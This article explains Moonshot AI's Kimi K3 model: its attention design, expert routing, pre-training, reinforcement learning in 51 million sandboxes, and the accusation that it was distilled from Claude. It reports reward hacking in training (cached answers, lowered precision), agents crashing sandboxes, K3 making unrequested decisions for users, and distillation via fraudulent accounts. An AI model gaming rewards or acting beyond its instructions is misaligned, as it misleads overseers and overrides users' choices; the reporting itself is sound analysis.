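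The delay between training and release can be long. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model underlying Fable 5, in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. If that is right, Anthropic had a model of this class 162 days before the public could download K3, rather than the 48 days between the two releases. Moonshot also had K3 for some time before it published the weights, so the gap between the two laboratories was shorter than 162 days by the length of that delay.

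Epoch AI's cyber index gives a partial view of the restricted models because it includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, five points more than GLM-5.3. Six months later, in mid-October, no open-weight model on the index had reached that score.

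## How Kimi K3 was built

Moonshot AI published K3's weights with a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (Kimi Team, 2026). Moonshot begins the report by complaining that other open-weight developers had quickly learned to make models reason longer and carry out long tasks, but had kept them near one trillion parameters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter's analysis, Moonshot expected this to make open-weight models more alike and leave them further behind proprietary ones. It therefore built K3 at 2.7 times the size of Kimi K2 and expanded the later training.

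### 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion at a time

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them, or 3.7 percent, to process each token. It uses so few because it is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Of K3's 93 layers, 92 have 896 experts each. In each of those layers, a small component called the router picks 16 experts, or 1.8 percent, for each token.

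The active share of the whole model is about twice that, because some parts of the network process every token. According to the dimensions on Moonshot's model card, each expert contains three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98 percent of the model. The 16 experts chosen in each layer add up to 49 billion parameters across all 92 layers. The other 55 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers.

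Sparsity reduces computation because the model does arithmetic only with the active parameters. At one multiplication and one addition per parameter, K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used all its parameters. Sparsity doesn't reduce memory use, because all 896 experts in each layer have to be ready in case the router picks different ones for the next token. One copy of the weights takes up about 5.56 terabytes in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, according to an article by Tencent Technology on K3's pre-training.

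Kimi K2 had 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion were active, and used 8 of its 384 experts for each token. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts but does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In K3, the feed-forward part consists of the experts.

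An ordinary attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The value holds the information the token passes on. For each new token, the layer compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The model has to keep every key and value in memory, and the work per token grows with the length of the text, so the millionth token requires a million comparisons.

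Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers, replaces this growing store with a grid of fixed size. Each KDA layer has 96 heads, which are attention units working side by side, and each head has a grid S of 128 by 128 numbers. The head updates S at every token t:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here, k_t is the token's key, scaled to length 1, and v_t is its value. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer also computes α_t, a list of 128 retention rates between 0 and 1, and β_t, a single number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to write. The formula combines three steps:

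1. **Forget.** The head multiplies each row of S by its own retention rate. A row with a rate near 1 can keep its contents through a long document, while a row with a low rate loses them within a few tokens.
2. **Erase.** The head looks up the value that S currently returns for the key k_t and removes a share β_t of it.
3. **Write.** The head adds the new value under that key, multiplied by β_t.

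To get its output, the head multiplies the token's query by the updated grid.

Suppose a program sets the variable x to 5 and later to 7, and both tokens produce the same key. A simpler form of linear attention, the family KDA belongs to, only adds new values to the grid, so looking up x would return 5 + 7 = 12. With β at 1, KDA erases the 5 before writing the 7, so the lookup returns 7.

KDA's memory does not grow with the text because each token changes the 16,384 numbers already in the grid instead of adding new ones. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walkthrough of the report and its code, puts the total for the 69 layers at about 232 megabytes per conversation, whether the conversation contains ten tokens or a million.

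But a grid of this size can't store a long text exactly. Once a text has more than 128 tokens, some of their keys must overlap, and a lookup returns a mixture of values. Each token also overwrites the grid, so a server can resume from an earlier point in a conversation only if it saved a copy of the grid at that point.

Moonshot had tested KDA in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model released in October 2025. Moonshot trained small models to reverse a sequence, recall the value paired with one of many keys, and keep track of a stack of items. At every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens, KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet, which has a single retention rate for the whole grid. On the first two tasks, KDA reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Moonshot also compared designs after training each on one trillion tokens. BestHub's *Inside Kimi Linear* describes these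 comparisons as preparation for K3, but adds that some of the benchmark settings were not perfectly fair.

K3 makes KDA run faster by limiting how close its retention rates can get to zero. Graphics chips are much quicker at multiplying large grids than at handling tokens one by one, so Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens together. A million tokens then need only 62,500 consecutive updates. The calculation divides by the product of up to 16 tokens' retention rates. In Kimi Linear, a rate could be so close to zero that the result was too large for BF16, and some of the work had to use a slower method. K3 keeps every rate above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so the result over 16 tokens can't exceed e⁸⁰, about 5.5 × 10³⁴, which BF16 can represent. All of the work can then use the chip's matrix units, which on Nvidia's H100 perform about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with 67 trillion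 for its general-purpose cores.

### The 24 full-attention layers

K3 keeps full attention in 24 layers because KDA can lose exact details. The pattern is three KDA layers followed by one full-attention layer, repeated 23 times, with one more full-attention layer at the end.

These 24 layers still store data for every token, but they use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to compress the keys and values of all heads into one short list. An MLA layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, compared with 49,152 for an ordinary layer with 96 heads.

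K3's memory use grows with the length of the text because of its MLA layers, but more slowly than if every layer used MLA. At the full length of 1,048,576 tokens, the 24 MLA layers need about 29 gigabytes, while 93 would need about 112. The hybrid design can reduce memory use by a factor of at most 93/24, or about 3.9. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, it needs more memory than MLA alone because the KDA grids have their full size from the start. Servers also have to manage two kinds of memory, as LMSYS (2026) notes in describing how it adapted its software to K3.

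Each of the 24 layers has a gate that can reduce its output. In ordinary attention, the weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and models often put much of that weight on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier study by other researchers in which a gate cut the first token's share from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent. That study tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Moonshot published test scores for K3's million-token context, but no measurements of where the attention goes.

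K3 also has no positional encoding, the usual way of giving a model each token's position in the text. It gets the order of the tokens from KDA, because older entries in the grid have faded more. Many models need their positional encoding adjusted before they can handle longer texts than they trained on, but K3 doesn't.

One published test of K3's long context used BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure information on the web. K3 scored 91.2 percent when its software condensed the history after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 percent when the software kept up to a million tokens without condensing. The scores suggest that K3 can work with very long text with little loss of accuracy, at least in web research.

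### Attention Residuals

In a standard model, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. By the last of 93 layers, an early layer's output is one of many in the total and is hard to separate from the rest.

Attention Residuals let each layer choose how much to take from earlier parts of the network. The method works like attention, but between layers instead of between tokens. Every layer has a learned query w, which it compares with the outputs b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on from earlier in the network. In simplified form, its input is

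h = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, where aᵢ = e^(w·bᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(w·bⱼ)

The weights a add up to 1. They vary by token because the outputs b do, so a layer can rely on an early result for one token and a recent one for the next.

Storing the output of every layer would take too much memory during training. Moonshot therefore divided the network into seven blocks of 12 layers and a final block of nine, and added up the outputs within each block. Each layer draws selectively on the sums from completed blocks, the running sum in its own block and the original token.

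According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot found that Attention Residuals consistently lowered the model's prediction error and slightly improved its test results, while adding about 4 percent more computation in training and 2 percent more in use. Raschka regards Attention Residuals as the only new component whose purpose is not efficiency.

### Stable LatentMoE and Quantile Balancing

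After attention, the token goes to the experts. K3's version of this step, Stable LatentMoE, works as follows:

1. The router gives each of the 896 experts a score for the token and selects the 16 with the highest scores.
2. The layer compresses the token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584.
3. The 16 experts process the compressed token, and the layer combines their outputs, weighted by the router's scores.
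4. The layer rescales the result to a standard size and expands it to 7,168 numbers.
5. Two shared experts, which process every token at full width, add their outputs.

"Latent" refers to the compression. During training, Moonshot spread the experts over many chips, and each token had to travel to the chips that held its experts. Halving each token's width halved that traffic, which helped make a pool of 896 experts practical.

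The "stable" part keeps numbers from growing too large as they pass through several multiplications in a row. The rescaling in the fourth step helps, as does SiTU-GLU, a new activation function (the nonlinear step inside each expert). SiTU-GLU multiplies two numbers after limiting the first to 4 and the second to 25, so the product can't exceed 100.

Large pools of experts can also become unbalanced. An expert that happens to do well early in training receives more tokens, learns more from them and then receives still more, while others receive nothing and stop learning. DeepSeek-V3 addressed this by adding a bias to each expert's score, which it lowered by a fixed amount if the expert was receiving too many tokens and raised if it was receiving too few. With nearly a thousand experts, a small fixed step adjusts too slowly and a large one overshoots.

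Quantile Balancing calculates the bias directly. In a batch of 5,600 tokens, for example, each expert should receive 5,600 × 16 / 896 = 100 tokens. For each token, the method uses the 17th-highest expert score, the first that misses selection, as a cutoff. It subtracts this cutoff from each expert's score to get a margin. It then sets each expert's bias so that adding it leaves exactly the target number of that expert's margins above zero. If an expert should receive two tokens and has margins of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, its bias is −0.1.

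The new biases apply to the next batch, so the balance is never exact. Moonshot's MoonEP software corrects the remaining imbalance by temporarily copying busy experts to chips with spare capacity until every chip has the same amount of work. The report contains a proof that a balanced arrangement always exists if each chip reserves a few extra places.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. K3's collection also contained images, which a 401-million-parameter encoder converts into a form the language model can process alongside words.

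Most developers start with an image encoder that has already learned to match pictures with captions. Moonshot compared this approach with an encoder trained from scratch as part of K3. The ready-made encoder caused frequent spikes in the size of the training updates, while the new one trained smoothly and did equally well on vision tests. According to Diogenes' research notes on the report, this result comes from a very large model with plenty of image data and may not apply to smaller projects.

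Moonshot trained K3 to handle long texts in four stages, raising the maximum length from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, then to 256,000 and finally a million in the closing phase of pre-training. Long texts take a lot of compute to train on, so Moonshot kept them to a small share of the total. It also found that long texts alone were not enough, because a model can predict most of the text in a long document from the few paragraphs just before it. So it shuffled and joined documents and smaller tasks into artificial examples that K3 could solve only by collecting information from the whole text, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

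Moonshot also tested two schedules for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. One lowered the rate gradually along a cosine curve, and the other held it steady and lowered it at the end. The best settings for one schedule work poorly for the other, so Moonshot tuned each one separately. The cosine schedule still produced the lower final error.

### Reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes

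A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet good at following instructions. After pre-training, Moonshot first trained K3 on examples of good work, mostly long tasks involving software tools. Specialized models from earlier Kimi generations produced these examples, and Moonshot reviewed them using automatic checks and human annotators.

Moonshot then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely. It trained nine separate models, one at each effort level (low, high and max) for each of general tasks, agentic tasks and coding. K3 offers all three effort levels, but Artificial Analysis' comparison with Opus 5 covers only low and max. Every problem had a token budget, and an attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot started with large budgets and reduced them to produce the models that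 reason less.

Agents built many of the tasks. They searched the web to expand a map of topics, from broad fields such as chemistry to narrow technical concepts. They then turned papers, blog posts and code on those topics into problems. In some tasks, the model received a goal, its constraints and a way to check its work, but no example of how to proceed. The reward depended on what the model had changed, not on its own report of success.

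Models trained this way often find ways to earn the reward without doing the work. Moonshot therefore gave K3 one checker for feedback and kept another hidden for the final grade. When the task was to speed up programs for graphics chips, K3 lost points for tricks such as storing answers from earlier runs or calculating with less precision. Moonshot also used a variety of agent software, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so that K3 would not depend on one set of tools.

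An agent that runs commands can break the computer it uses, so Moonshot's AgentENV software provides sandboxes, which are small virtual machines isolated from the host computer. An earlier kind of sandbox, which shared the host's operating system, crashed when agents behaved aggressively. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes from about 1.5 million starting configurations during K3's training and evaluation.

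The sandboxes are idle most of the time, because waiting for the model's next command can take up 98 percent of a sandbox's lifetime. AgentENV can save a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. AgentENV can also copy a finished sandbox so that the grader can run tests without changing the original.

Neurohive reports that K3's scores and the number of steps it took per task both rose with the amount of reinforcement learning. As a side effect of the emphasis on long, difficult tasks, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Moonshot lists this among K3's limitations in its launch post and advises users who need firm limits to spell them out.

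### Nine teachers and one student

Moonshot wanted to release a single model, so it combined the nine models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. All nine were Moonshot's own, so this step is unrelated to the accusation that the company distilled K3 from Claude.

In the simplest form of distillation, a student model learns to imitate text that a teacher model has written. This works less well for long tasks, because the student trains only on situations the teacher got into and gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes.

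Moonshot used on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and the teacher evaluates each token. The teacher is the one that matches the type of task and the effort level. In outline, the reward for a token is

r = log(probability the teacher gave it / probability the student gave it)

with a limit on how large r can become. If the student chose a token to which it gave a probability of 10 percent and the teacher would have given it 40 percent, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39, and the student becomes more likely to choose that token again. If the probabilities were the other way round, the reward would be −1.39.

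This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward for completing a task comes only once, at the end. The method requires the teacher's exact probabilities for text the student wrote, which Moonshot has because it runs the teachers itself.

Throughout these later stages, Moonshot trained K3 to work with expert weights rounded to four bits each. The released model is therefore adapted to the rounding, which would otherwise make it somewhat less accurate.

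### The claim of 2.5 times better efficiency

Moonshot reports that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, meaning that K3's design needs about 40% as much pre-training computation to reach the same validation loss. Validation loss is the model's prediction error on text it has not trained on. Moonshot made the comparison by fitting a curve for each design that relates pre-training computation to validation loss.

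K3 may still have taken more computation to train than K2, even if the efficiency figure is right. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, that it trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, but it gave no number for K3. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for K2. If K3 trained on the same number of tokens, it needed 9.7 × 10²⁴, about three times as many. The efficiency claim would then mean that K2's design would have needed 24 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times K2's total, to reach K3's loss.

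The 2.5-fold gain comes from the new architecture, better data and better training settings. Moonshot retuned the batch size, the learning rate, the number of tokens per parameter and the proportions of the network for K3. It did not publish how much each change contributed. Someone who adopts K3's architecture but trains on different data can't expect the full gain.

Validation loss also has limits as a measure. If K3's training data resembled the validation text more closely than K2's did, K3's loss would be lower even without a better design. The measure counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out the time and money spent moving data between chips. It also covers only pre-training, so we can't use it to tell how much of K3's 13-point lead over Kimi K2.6 on the Intelligence Index came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning.

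Moonshot tested the effects of some parts of the design with ablations, experiments that change or remove one part and keep the rest the same.

| Part of the design | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | comparisons with other designs in small models and Kimi Linear |
| Attention Residuals | lower loss and slightly better test results |
| Cosine schedule | lower loss, with the best settings for each schedule |
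| Image encoder trained from scratch | smoother training, equal vision scores |
| Quantile Balancing | a proof and a mathematical derivation |
| SiTU-GLU | a proven limit on the size of its output |
| Per-Head Muon | an explanation of its purpose |
| Training data | a description of the methods |

Per-Head Muon is a training algorithm that calculates the updates for each attention head separately. Neither Neurohive nor *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes an experiment showing how much any of the methods in the last four rows improved the finished model. The proofs show that the experts can share the work evenly and that the numbers stay within bounds, but a model can train stably without being any better at its tasks.

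No one appears to have reproduced the 2.5 efficiency figure. The closest attempt is an independent version of K3's architecture by Tim Rots (2026). It has 2.778 trillion parameters in total and 104.1 billion active, almost exactly Moonshot's figures, which confirms that the published description is consistent. Rots trained only a version with 20 million parameters and had to fill in nine details that the report's specification table leaves open. Repeating the efficiency measurement would require Moonshot's training data for both K2 and K3.

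Other developers have adopted parts of the design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses both KDA and Attention Residuals. KDA is in 36 of its 48 layers, the same three-to-one pattern as in K3. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA. These teams evidently found the components worth using, which is better evidence than Moonshot's claims alone, but it doesn't confirm any specific figure Moonshot reported.

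### What Moonshot did not disclose

Moonshot released K3's weights and much of the software around it, including MoonEP, AgentENV and part of the KDA code. It described how it collected the training data but did not release the data. Tencent Technology notes that Moonshot also did not disclose how many tokens it trained K3 on, the number and type of chips it used in the main pre-training run, or how many hours they ran.

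The missing figures make it hard to estimate how much computing K3's training took. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, using H100 chips at 40 percent of their maximum speed, pre-training would have taken about 6.8 million chip-hours, or about ten weeks on 4,000 chips. The true figure could easily be twice as high, since developers often train larger models on more data. Reinforcement learning would add further chip-hours.

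Tencent Technology assumed that Moonshot had the equivalent of several thousand chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but no large installation of the newer Blackwell systems. But the American government says that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign cloud services to train its models, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. American export rules bar the sale of Blackwell systems to China.

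In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing a deal by Moonshot to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 32 would hold 256, far too few to account for K3's pre-training. Moonshot's own publications are weak evidence of which chips it used for training, since the chips they name were used in testing K3. These include Nvidia's L20, its H20 (a weaker Hopper chip designed for the Chinese market), and a processor from another, unnamed vendor.

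### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Raschka's comparison of the two models shows that K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and changes the other 24. In K3, those 24 layers compare each new token with all the preceding text. In K3.1 Pro, they use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, or about one in 500 in a million-token text, and the layer attends only to those. The selection changes with every new token, so the model still has to keep the whole text in memory, but attention takes much less computation.

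## The accusation that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude

The training that Moonshot documented for K3 used nine teacher models, all its own. On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's launch, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had also "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). If he was right, K3 came close to Claude partly because it was trained on Claude's outputs.

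### How distillation through an API works

A developer that distills a competitor's model can't see inside it and has to work with the text that comes back. The process has roughly four steps:

1. The developer writes prompts for the skill it wants, such as repairing a program, and generates thousands of variations.
2. It sends them to the stronger model through the API and stores the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
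4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token.

In the fourth step, the error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the stronger model wrote. If p is 10 percent, the error is 2.30. Training that raises p to 40 percent lowers the error to 0.92. After enough examples, the student tends to break problems down, call tools and check its work the way the stronger model does.

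A stored answer contains the teacher's words but not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives. Moonshot had those probabilities for its own nine teachers, which let it correct K3 on K3's own attempts. With Claude, it would have had only text. The teacher's reasoning may also be missing, though a distiller can ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer.

The stronger model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning or supply the training tasks. The student then never copies the stronger model's sentences, so it doesn't necessarily end up sounding like that model.

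None of this transfers the teacher's weights, its design or the systems used to train it. Facts transfer only if somebody asks the teacher for them, so distillation is a poor explanation for K3's 46 percent accuracy on AA-Omniscience's factual questions, up from 33 percent for Kimi K2.6. Distillation also can't replace pre-training. Anthropic has attributed at most 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. At 2,000 tokens each, that would be 46 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. Even at 20,000 tokens each, it would be only 3 percent. But the later stages of training use far less data, so a few billion tokens of good examples can matter a lot there.

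### Washington's accusation and the replies

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot ran an internal platform for distilling American models that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to train K3.

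In a post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios condemned only large-scale, covert distillation and called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened Chinese companies with financial sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations that American firms need a licence to supply. He also said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models in many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. He did not name the companies or give technical evidence, according to *Bessent warns Chinese AI firms could face US sanctions over IP theft*.

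Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and called adversarial distillation industrial espionage, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

Moonshot denied the accusation to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, according to the German broadcaster DW. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied more pointedly, writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and added, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the post and AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted.

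The copyright objection is to the word "theft" and doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation. The alleged conduct could have happened even if neither copyright nor export law covers it.

China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed alongside its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

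The ministry had a point about American companies. Asia Times reported that Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, started the later training of its Inkling model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to download, while Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. Someone who objects to the deception can therefore condemn the alleged distillation of Claude and still accept Thinking Machines Lab's use of K2.5.

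After the July threats, the Commerce Department investigated whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official said talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were only preliminary. A new rule that took effect on 19 November addresses computing power, requiring licenses to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad.

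### What Anthropic says it found

Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months before Kratsios did. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 23 February 2026) attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The prompts focused on reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. Moonshot allegedly later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The post also accused two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

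According to Anthropic, such developers use proxy services, which resell Claude through networks of fake accounts and replace each banned account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. A single prompt, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are suspicious. Anthropic connected the campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

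On 11 September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, puts the alleged traffic at more than 23 million exchanges through 5,380 fraudulent accounts between May and July. That is about 46 exchanges per account per day if every account lasted the three months, which a busy programmer could reach. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the same thing and said that the diverted prompts exposed sensitive military and government data.

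Rerouting by itself is reselling and doesn't have to lead to training. But it would give a developer real customers' problems with Claude's solutions, which are better training data than invented prompts.

It could in principle also have distorted K3's first test results. Artificial Analysis published K3's score of 57 on 17 July, when outsiders could reach the model only through Moonshot. If testers' requests had gone to Claude, the score would have partly reflected Claude's performance. That would have been hard to hide for long, because the weights came out ten days later, and anyone with the hardware has since been able to rerun the tests on a copy with no connection to Claude.

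### The fifteen days

Xian's joke leaves out about three days in June. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restrictions on it to 12 June, so Moonshot could have used the model during those days and again in the first half of July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, still thought this was too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

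Hancock must be right about most of K3's training. Pre-training alone would have taken about ten weeks on 4,000 H100 chips if K3 was trained on as much text as K2, and the reinforcement learning came after that.

A late addition could have been quick, though. In February, Anthropic described how MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Training K3 on a billion tokens of Fable's answers would take about 440 hours on one H100 running at 40 percent of full speed, or less than half an hour on 1,000 of them. Fitting that training into Moonshot's process would have been harder. Moonshot first trained K3 on worked examples, then produced the nine specialized models, then merged them. Using Fable's answers in July would have meant repeating some of these steps, or adding a last round of training and checking that it did no damage. Fable's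 answers could have helped refine K3, but they can't have been the main source of its abilities.

The timing does not rule out distillation from older Claude models, which had been available for months. They could also have influenced K3 indirectly. Moonshot says that specialized models from earlier Kimi generations wrote many of K3's worked examples. If those models had learned from Claude, K3 would have picked up some of Claude's habits even if its training data contained no text written by Claude.

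### What would count as proof

Account records can show who sent which prompts, and how many, but not what the recipient did with the answers. Only Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, has the records, and it used its February findings to argue for export controls. Its claims are specific enough for a court or an outside auditor to check, but nobody has published such a check. If Kratsios' information came from Anthropic, the two accusations rest on the same evidence.

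A model's resemblance to Claude is weaker evidence of distillation because it can have other causes. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, as one would expect from a model trained on Claude's answers. But the web is full of text that Claude wrote, and any developer that collects web pages collects some of it. Moonshot also trained K3 inside Claude Code, among other agent programs, and Anthropic wrote Claude Code's instructions for Claude.

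A real watermark would be much better evidence. One kind secretly favors half of the vocabulary at each step, with a key that decides which half. About 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are favored, but a model trained on watermarked text may pick up a slight preference, say 51 percent. In a million tokens, chance would move the share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so an extra point would be unmistakable. Because K3's weights are public, whoever holds the key could generate as much text as necessary for the test. If Anthropic had introduced a new key with Fable 5, a positive result would also rule out older web text as the source. Bessent may have had something like this in mind, but nobody can assess the claim without a method or a result.

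K3's training data would come closest to settling the question, but Moonshot has not released it.

Based on the published evidence, Moonshot probably collected large numbers of Claude's answers. Anthropic has reported it twice, with figures, and Moonshot's general denial doesn't explain the accounts. There is much less evidence for the claim about Fable 5.

### What the answer would mean for the gap

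If K3 depended heavily on Claude, its closeness to Opus 5 would be partly due to Anthropic's own progress, since each better Claude would also be a better model to distill from. A developer relying on distillation in this way would stay a few months behind however fast the leader improved, and the lag that Epoch AI measured did stay between three and four months while the leading models improved. K3 also did best in the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, above all coding and tool use. Just Security reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, has called theft by distillation part of the reason for Chinese models' rapid progress. On this view, the three-point gap in August is weak evidence of what Moonshot could do alone, and American companies could widen the gap by guarding their models better.

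Moonshot's defenders can answer that many developers had Claude's outputs and only one built K3. Anthropic's own February figures support them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude reported in February | Best model on index v4.1 in early June |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | V4 Pro, 44 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Kimi K2.6, 44 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | M3, 44 |

MiniMax allegedly took more than 80 times as many answers as DeepSeek and got the same score. Anthropic counted only what it detected, and DeepSeek may have distilled other models, since OpenAI has also accused it of distilling American models. Still, the number of answers taken didn't decide how well a model scored. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks to Alibaba, more than it has ever attributed to Moonshot, and Alibaba had no open-weight model that matched K3 that summer.

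Imitation also doesn't explain some of K3's results well. K3 beat Fable 5 at building websites in blind votes, and on private office work it nearly matched Fable 5's analysis but had weak presentation. Copying would more likely produce strong presentation and weaker analysis, because style is easier to copy. Moonshot's new attention method is real, and other developers have adopted it. Moonshot also created 51 million sandboxes to train and evaluate K3, more than two for every exchange in Anthropic's September figure.

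The two positions are partly compatible, because Claude's answers could have helped a model that was already strong. Nobody has measured how much they helped. If they accounted for a third of K3's 13-point lead over K2.6, K3 would have scored about 53 in July without them, eight points behind Opus 5 instead of four, but still two ahead of GLM-5.2. If they accounted for the whole lead, K3 would have been 17 points behind Opus 5 without them.

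Restricting access can affect only later models, since K3's weights are already public. Some evidence from the autumn suggests that it works. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad.

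Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to testing how well Moonshot can do without Claude. Moonshot presented the model six weeks after Anthropic said it had disrupted the distillation campaigns, and it scored 11 points higher than K3 on the same version of the index. However, Moonshot could still have been using Claude's answers collected by July, or accounts that Anthropic never found. The first Kimi model trained from scratch after the disruption will be a better test.

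## What it costs to run each model

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for Opus 5. K3 therefore costs 60 percent as much per token. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many input and output tokens the model uses to complete it.

### Why price per token and cost per task differ

An API bill mainly covers new input, cached input and output. Customers also pay the output price for the model's reasoning. Cached input is text the model has already read, and it costs less because the provider has stored the results of processing it. Both companies discount it by 90 percent, to $0.30 per million tokens for K3 and $0.50 for Opus 5. According to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic charges $6.25 per million tokens to put text into the cache, 25 percent more than its standard input price.

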